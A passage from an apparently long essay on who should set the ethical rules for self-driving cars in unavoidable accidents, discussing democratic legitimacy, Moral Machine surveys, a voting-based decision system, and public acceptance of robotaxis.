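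The revised list treated both kinds of cirrhosis alike, but excluded patients who continued the habits that had damaged their first liver, because a transplant was much less likely to work for them. A patient's drinking therefore still mattered as evidence of whether a transplant would work, but not as a reason to punish them. Applied to driving, the same approach gives a reason to steer away from an overweight person if their weight makes them more likely to die, and no reason to hit them.

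Blame would also have to apply consistently. Smokers, mountaineers and people who work 80 hours a week risk their health too, and an athlete may have ruined both knees through years of training. A car that penalised only overweight people would single them out because a camera can detect their supposed fault but not the others.

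## Who may set the limit: surveys, commissions, parliaments and courts

People can agree that everyone has a right to equal treatment and still disagree about whether that right forbids a car from sparing children ahead of adults or from taking people's chances of survival into account. Someone has to settle the disagreement, and it is not obvious that a commission of experts should have more say than the public.

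### The democratic objection

Waldron (2006), in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, opposes letting judges strike down laws that an elected legislature has passed. The argument assumes a society with fair elections and independent courts, where most people care about individual and minority rights. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People who take rights seriously still disagree, in good faith, about what those rights require.
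2. They need a procedure for settling such disagreements, and it should treat them as equals.
3. Electing a legislature gives each person as much say as possible while giving everyone else the same.
4. Judges also disagree about rights and settle the matter by majority vote, but they represent nobody.
5. Nobody has shown that judges reach better answers about rights, so the legislature should have the last word.

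Much of what Waldron writes about courts also applies to expert bodies. A citizen who thinks that cars should spare children could ask why the 14 members of the Ethics Commission should count for more than any other 14 people. The members knew more than most people about law and engineering, which helps in predicting a rule's effects, but it is less clear that they knew more about whether a child has a stronger claim to be spared. Paulo and colleagues cite a study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, who found no evidence that philosophical expertise makes people's moral judgements less sensitive to the order and wording of questions. Savulescu and colleagues warn that relying on philosophers' intuitions could replace the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few".

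Jean-François Bonnefon, who helped run the Moral Machine, has made a milder complaint about the German commission. Bonnefon sees nothing wrong with trusting well-informed specialists, but regrets that citizens had no chance to state their preferences, especially where the specialists disagreed. The commission's members disagreed about numbers of victims, so the complaint is stronger on that question than on personal features.

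Waldron also argues that a majority does not always act tyrannically when it outvotes people on a question of rights. The worry arises when the people who lose the vote are also those whose rights are at stake, as when white legislators outvote black ones to preserve white privilege. This happens in the imaginary town of 100 people, where the ten homeless residents lose the vote by 90 to 10 and then bear the whole risk.

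In a footnote, Waldron accepts a limit on majority voting that Ronald Dworkin had suggested in conversation. Under this limit, the passengers in an overcrowded lifeboat should not vote on who goes overboard, but they may vote on a general rule for deciding, such as drawing straws or making the oldest person leave.

A rule for cars is general, so Waldron's footnote seems to let a majority choose one that disfavours the old. But everyone in a lifeboat can probably see who is oldest, so voting for such a rule there is not very different from voting against that person. The distinction between choosing a general rule and voting against a particular person is stronger when voters do not know whom the rule will harm. Young people who vote for a rule on age will one day be old, but most people who vote to spare executives can be fairly sure that they will never be homeless.

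### Groups that cannot protect themselves

The legal scholar John Hart Ely replied to the democratic objection in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980). He agreed that elected majorities should decide most questions, but thought that courts should step in when the political process does not deserve trust, such as when a majority repeatedly disadvantages a minority out of prejudice. Majorities are poor judges of their own prejudice because prejudiced people rarely think they are prejudiced.

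Ely was developing a footnote in a 1938 US Supreme Court decision. The footnote suggested that prejudice against "discrete and insular minorities" may stop the usual political processes from protecting them. Waldron accepts that the case against judicial review fails for such groups. To qualify, a group must have more than a record of losing votes. Its members must be so isolated that they share few interests with other people and cannot build coalitions, and they must face hostility, which may be unconscious.

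Homeless people fit this description well. They make up less than 1% of Germany's population, and those without a registered address have to apply to get onto the electoral roll. Few housed voters expect to become homeless.

Overweight people fit it less well. About half of German adults are overweight, and they live in the same families and belong to the same parties as everyone else. But a group's size protects it only if its members see a common interest, and many overweight people share the general dislike of fatness. The Moral Machine's "large" characters also represent a smaller group than this half of adults, which includes people who are only slightly overweight.

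The reply is weakest for old people. About two in five of those eligible to vote in Germany's 2025 election were 60 or over, and most younger voters hope to reach that age. Children cannot vote. Paulo and colleagues imagine a population that is 70% elderly and votes to save the elderly instead of the young, as an example of a majority acting against an identifiable minority. Someone who relied only on Ely would therefore worry more about a rule that neglected children than one that neglected old people.

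Experts and judges may not be the best people to protect a group that needs it. Waldron points out that the usual case for courts assumes sympathy for the minority is strongest among elites. If ordinary people are more sympathetic, elections will serve the minority better. Bigman and Gray's respondents mostly wanted cars to ignore status, so an elected parliament may be able to protect homeless people from cars that weigh status.

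### What the German parliament settled

The Ethics Commission could only advise. The ban became law because the elected Bundestag passed the government's bill in May 2021. Parliament also departed from the Commission's rules by leaving the ban on offsetting victims out of the Act. A citizen who objects to the enacted ban can therefore campaign for a different majority, which answers most of the complaint about 14 unelected experts.

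The EU's ban has a weaker democratic basis. The European Commission adopted it in an implementing regulation, a detailed measure that the Commission may issue under powers given to it by EU legislation. Few voters are likely to have heard of the ban.

If a future German majority replaced the ban with a rule that spared executives, the Federal Constitutional Court would probably strike the rule down as a violation of human dignity. Parliament could not amend the constitution to permit such a rule, because the Basic Law does not allow amendments that affect the principle of human dignity. Waldron's objection applies fully here, since a few judges would have the last word on what dignity requires, and they disagree among themselves too.

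In *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, Fallon (2008) answers Waldron by arguing that legislators and judges should both be able to veto laws that might reasonably seem to violate fundamental rights. The argument does not claim that judges understand rights better than legislators do. An additional veto makes sense if failing to protect a right is usually worse than protecting it too much, much as criminal trials accept some wrongful acquittals to avoid wrongful convictions.

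That is a good argument for a veto on using social status. A mistaken ban would cause hardly any deaths, whereas mistakenly allowing cars to use status would put homeless people in more danger. The argument is weaker for a veto on using survival chances, because a court that wrongly stopped cars from using them could cause additional deaths.

### If the next survey reversed

Suppose a new survey reverses Bigman and Gray's result, and 84.7% of respondents want cars to take status into account and spare executives. If the original figure were the only argument for the ban, its supporters would now have to oppose it. Any who would still keep the ban must have another reason, and it would be clearer to give that reason from the start.

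Critics of the ban who cite the Moral Machine to argue that cars should spare children can take the same test. They could ask whether they would change their minds if the next million respondents preferred to spare 40-year-olds. Most would probably say no, because they think children have a stronger claim whatever the survey finds.

The test separates support for a rule from whether the rule is justified. Support affects whether parliament passes the rule, how willingly companies comply and how long the rule lasts, but it does not make the rule right. Savulescu and colleagues argue, for example, that policymakers should ignore a preference for saving one's own ethnic group, however strong it is.

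A reversal may still be worth investigating. If people turned against a rule after several years of accident reports, they might have noticed a harm that the experts had underestimated. But if they turned against it after a campaign that blamed homeless people for crime, lawmakers would have better evidence of the campaign's influence than of a fault in the rule.

| Choice of rule | Main consideration | If the majority changed its mind |
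|---|---|---|
| Ignore status or spare executives | Sparing executives normally saves no additional lives and treats homeless people as worth less | Keep ignoring status |
| Ignore survival chances or use them | Using them could save lives but puts fit people at greater risk | Find out whether people have noticed a new reason |
| Stay on course or draw lots, when one person is in danger on each side | Both rules ignore personal features | Changing the rule is reasonable |

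### What surveys can contribute

John Harris calls the Moral Machine "useless". Paulo and colleagues report that he compares it to finding out whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they prefer. They reply that both majorities and individual philosophers can be wrong about morality, and that democracies may consult public preferences when they change the law, as long as they respect constitutional rights.

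Harris's comparison is an effective objection to treating a survey result as proof, but surveys can still answer other questions, such as which biases people have. For example, Moral Machine visitors' choices on status differed from their slider settings, which gives engineers a reason to check for status bias in any system that learns from human choices. The federal government rejected Oregon's telephone survey as a basis for rationing, but the survey was useful evidence of how people rate life with a disability.

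Surveys can also reveal reasons that experts have missed. Savulescu and colleagues describe an "Intensive Care Lifeboat" study in which participants decided which of two infants to save. Participants tended to save the infant who would live much longer, but when the difference was small, such as 40 years against 41, they tended to prefer tossing a coin. A general liking for coin tosses does not explain this, since 107 of 109 participants chose to save five lives over one. Maximising years of life would mean saving the infant who would live one year longer. The answers suggest that a small gain may not justify denying someone an equal chance, and an expert committee could consider whether this is right.

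Finally, a survey can help lawmakers choose among acceptable rules, such as staying on course, choosing at random or alternating. If rights and safety give no reason to prefer one of them, parliament should probably choose the one that most people prefer.

### Letting models of voters decide

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues went further and built a system that uses survey answers to choose the victim. They trained it on 18.3 million Moral Machine choices from 1.3 million people, described it in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), and presented it at a conference in 2018 as a proof of concept.

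The system describes each possible outcome by 23 features, including how many executives, homeless people and other characters would die. It then learns how much weight each voter gives to each feature. If β is a voter's list of weights, and x and z are two outcomes, the probability that the voter prefers x is:

P(x preferred to z) = Φ(β · (x − z))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the difference between the two scores into a probability. A car could not consult 1.3 million models in an emergency, so the researchers averaged the weights in advance:

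β̂ = (β₁ + β₂ + … + β_N) / N

In an accident, the car would choose the outcome with the highest score under β̂. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, when preferences take this form, that outcome is a winner under many common voting rules, so nobody has to decide which voting rule the car should use.

If the car must hit either an executive or a homeless person and everything else is equal, only the weights for these two characters matter. Moral Machine respondents spared the higher-status side about 67.5% of the time, so the averaged weights very probably favour the executive. The car would then hit the homeless person in every such accident, not just 67.5% of them, because it always chooses the outcome with the higher score.

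As with the AMCE, the average can also point the opposite way from the majority. Suppose that 40% of voters give sparing the executive a weight of 3, and the other 60% lean the other way with a weight of −1. The average is:

0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × (−1) = 0.6

The car would spare the executive even though most voters would spare the homeless person.

Noothigattu and colleagues report that their averaged model agreed with a simulated vote among the individual models in 98.2% of 3,000 test cases with two options. This accuracy figure shows that averaging changed few results, but it is not evidence that the decisions were morally right.

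Each individual model was also based on only about 14 choices. In a test with artificial voters, the system identified the right winner 84.3% of the time when it had 30 choices from each. The researchers expect much of the noise from careless answers to cancel out across voters. That is reasonable for random mistakes, but a prejudice that many voters share will not cancel out.

They recognise some of these problems. They ask whether gender and profession should influence who lives, and would use the system only if legal constraints had not already determined what to do. In Germany, the car would have to ignore the weights for executives and homeless people. The two outcomes would then tie, and someone would still have to choose a tie-breaking rule.

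*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out that Awad had called the Moral Machine's purpose purely descriptive, although three of the project's authors also worked on the voting system. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that they realised only later that the data could be used to automate decisions. Visitors who judged imaginary accidents on a website did not necessarily mean to vote on how real cars should behave.

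A related project with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, is easier to defend. It asked a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees how to distribute donated food. The people it asked knew the work, many compared up to 100 pairs of options, and the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. The stakes were also lower, because participants were choosing which organisation should receive a donation rather than who should die.

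### Testing public views against ethical theories

Savulescu and colleagues give public opinion a less direct role. Their procedure, collective reflective equilibrium in practice, has three main stages:

1. **Screening:** Researchers discard preferences that depend on wording, mood or an unrepresentative sample, and check where possible whether people act as they say they would.
2. **Deliberation:** Policymakers and experts compare the remaining preferences with several ethical theories and with existing principles and guidelines. Citizens' juries can discuss the issue first.
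3. **Democratic decision:** The resulting policy goes through the normal political process.

A public preference gains weight if several ethical theories support it. If all or most reasonable theories reject it, policymakers should dismiss it, however popular it is. When the theories disagree, Savulescu and colleagues give no fixed rule, but they suggest giving more weight to theories that reflect the public's views.

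The procedure tests four preferences against Kantian, utilitarian and contractualist theories. All three theories rule out sparing women over men. Utilitarianism and contractualism support saving more people, as does the public. Preferences based on age and disability need further deliberation, because utilitarianism and contractualism may allow these factors to count, at least when the differences are large.

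Savulescu and colleagues do not discuss social status, but the preference for sparing executives would have trouble at the first stage. They consider the Moral Machine's data fairly robust overall. But most people choose to treat people equally regardless of status when a survey offers that option, so the preference seems to depend heavily on how researchers ask.

If the preference for sparing executives over homeless people did reach the second stage, the Kantian theory would reject it immediately. The other two theories give less clear answers. Savulescu and colleagues suggest that someone who did not know whether they would be the younger or the older victim would want the younger one to survive, because that person has more life ahead. But executives also tend to live longer than homeless people, and more comfortably. By the same reasoning, someone who did not know which they would be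 might prefer that the executive survive.

Deliberators could reject the preference for executives on several grounds. A utilitarian could count the fear and stigma it would cause. A contractualist could compare the two people's objections, as Scanlon does, or argue that a car should not add to a disadvantage society has already imposed. They would also consult anti-discrimination law. The procedure would therefore probably reject the preference, but largely because of how the deliberators interpret the theories.

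This brings back part of the democratic objection, because someone has to choose the deliberators and decide which theories are reasonable. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* concedes that it is not exactly clear how to decide which should give way when a theory and an intuition conflict. Sending the policy to parliament afterwards helps, since elected representatives can reject it.

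A citizens' jury would also help, because its members could question engineers, hear from people the rule might harm and change their minds. But random selection could leave out some of the groups affected. If 0.5% of the population is homeless, a random panel of 100 has about a 61% chance of including no homeless people, so the organisers of a panel on status would need to invite some deliberately.

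### Whether people would refuse the cars

Awad and colleagues fear that people will reject cars whose rules they dislike, which could lead to many deaths. If driverless cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, and an unpopular rule reduced their use, and so the benefit, by 2%, about 20 more people would die each year. That is far more than the rule itself would affect if dilemmas occurred about once a year. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths might then accept an unfair rule to get more people into safer cars.

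Some survey evidence suggests that rules matter to buyers. Savulescu and colleagues cite an earlier study by members of the Moral Machine team, in which 76% of participants preferred cars that save the most lives. But when participants rated from 1 to 100 how likely they were to buy a car, the typical rating was 50 for one that protected them and their family and 19 for one that would sacrifice them. They were also less likely to buy a self-driving car if the government required it to minimise deaths. These answers concern whether a car protects its own passengers, so they are weak evidence that anyone would refuse a car because it ignored the status or age of pedestrians.

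Experience with robotaxis gives little sign that such rules affect demand. Waymo, a US robotaxi company, provided more than 14 million trips in 2025, and most passengers presumably did not know what its software would do if it had to choose whom to harm in an unavoidable accident. Their willingness to ride does not show that they would accept whatever rule the company chose, because they might react differently if they knew the rule. Pedestrians also have not chosen to share the road with these cars.

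The incidents that damaged trust in robotaxis mostly raised concerns other than whom a car should spare. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and dragged her about six metres while pulling over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and the US road safety regulator opened an investigation. This supports Awad and colleagues' view that harm to children attracts particular attention, but the regulator asked whether the car had been cautious enough near a school, not whom else it could have hit.

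Even good evidence that customers want a discriminatory rule does not necessarily justify it. In the 1971 case *Diaz v. Pan American World Airways*, the airline defended its refusal to hire male flight attendants partly by showing that passengers preferred women. A US appeals court rejected this defence because anti-discrimination law was meant in part to overcome customers' prejudices. A carmaker that programmed its cars to spare executives in order to attract wealthy buyers would be relying on a similar defence, and its rule would do much more serious harm to the people it disadvantaged.

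Letting each owner choose would not solve the problem either. Savulescu and colleagues expect people to program their cars to save their own families and others like themselves. They argue that governments should set the rules and, if people hesitate to buy more ethical cars, use incentives or even compulsion. Barring every manufacturer from using status would also prevent any of them from attracting buyers with a car that spares executives.

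Public acceptance should count for more when none of the available rules wrongs anyone. If people would ride in cars that stay on course but not in cars that draw lots, and the two rules would kill the same number of people, parliament would have a good reason to require cars to stay on course.
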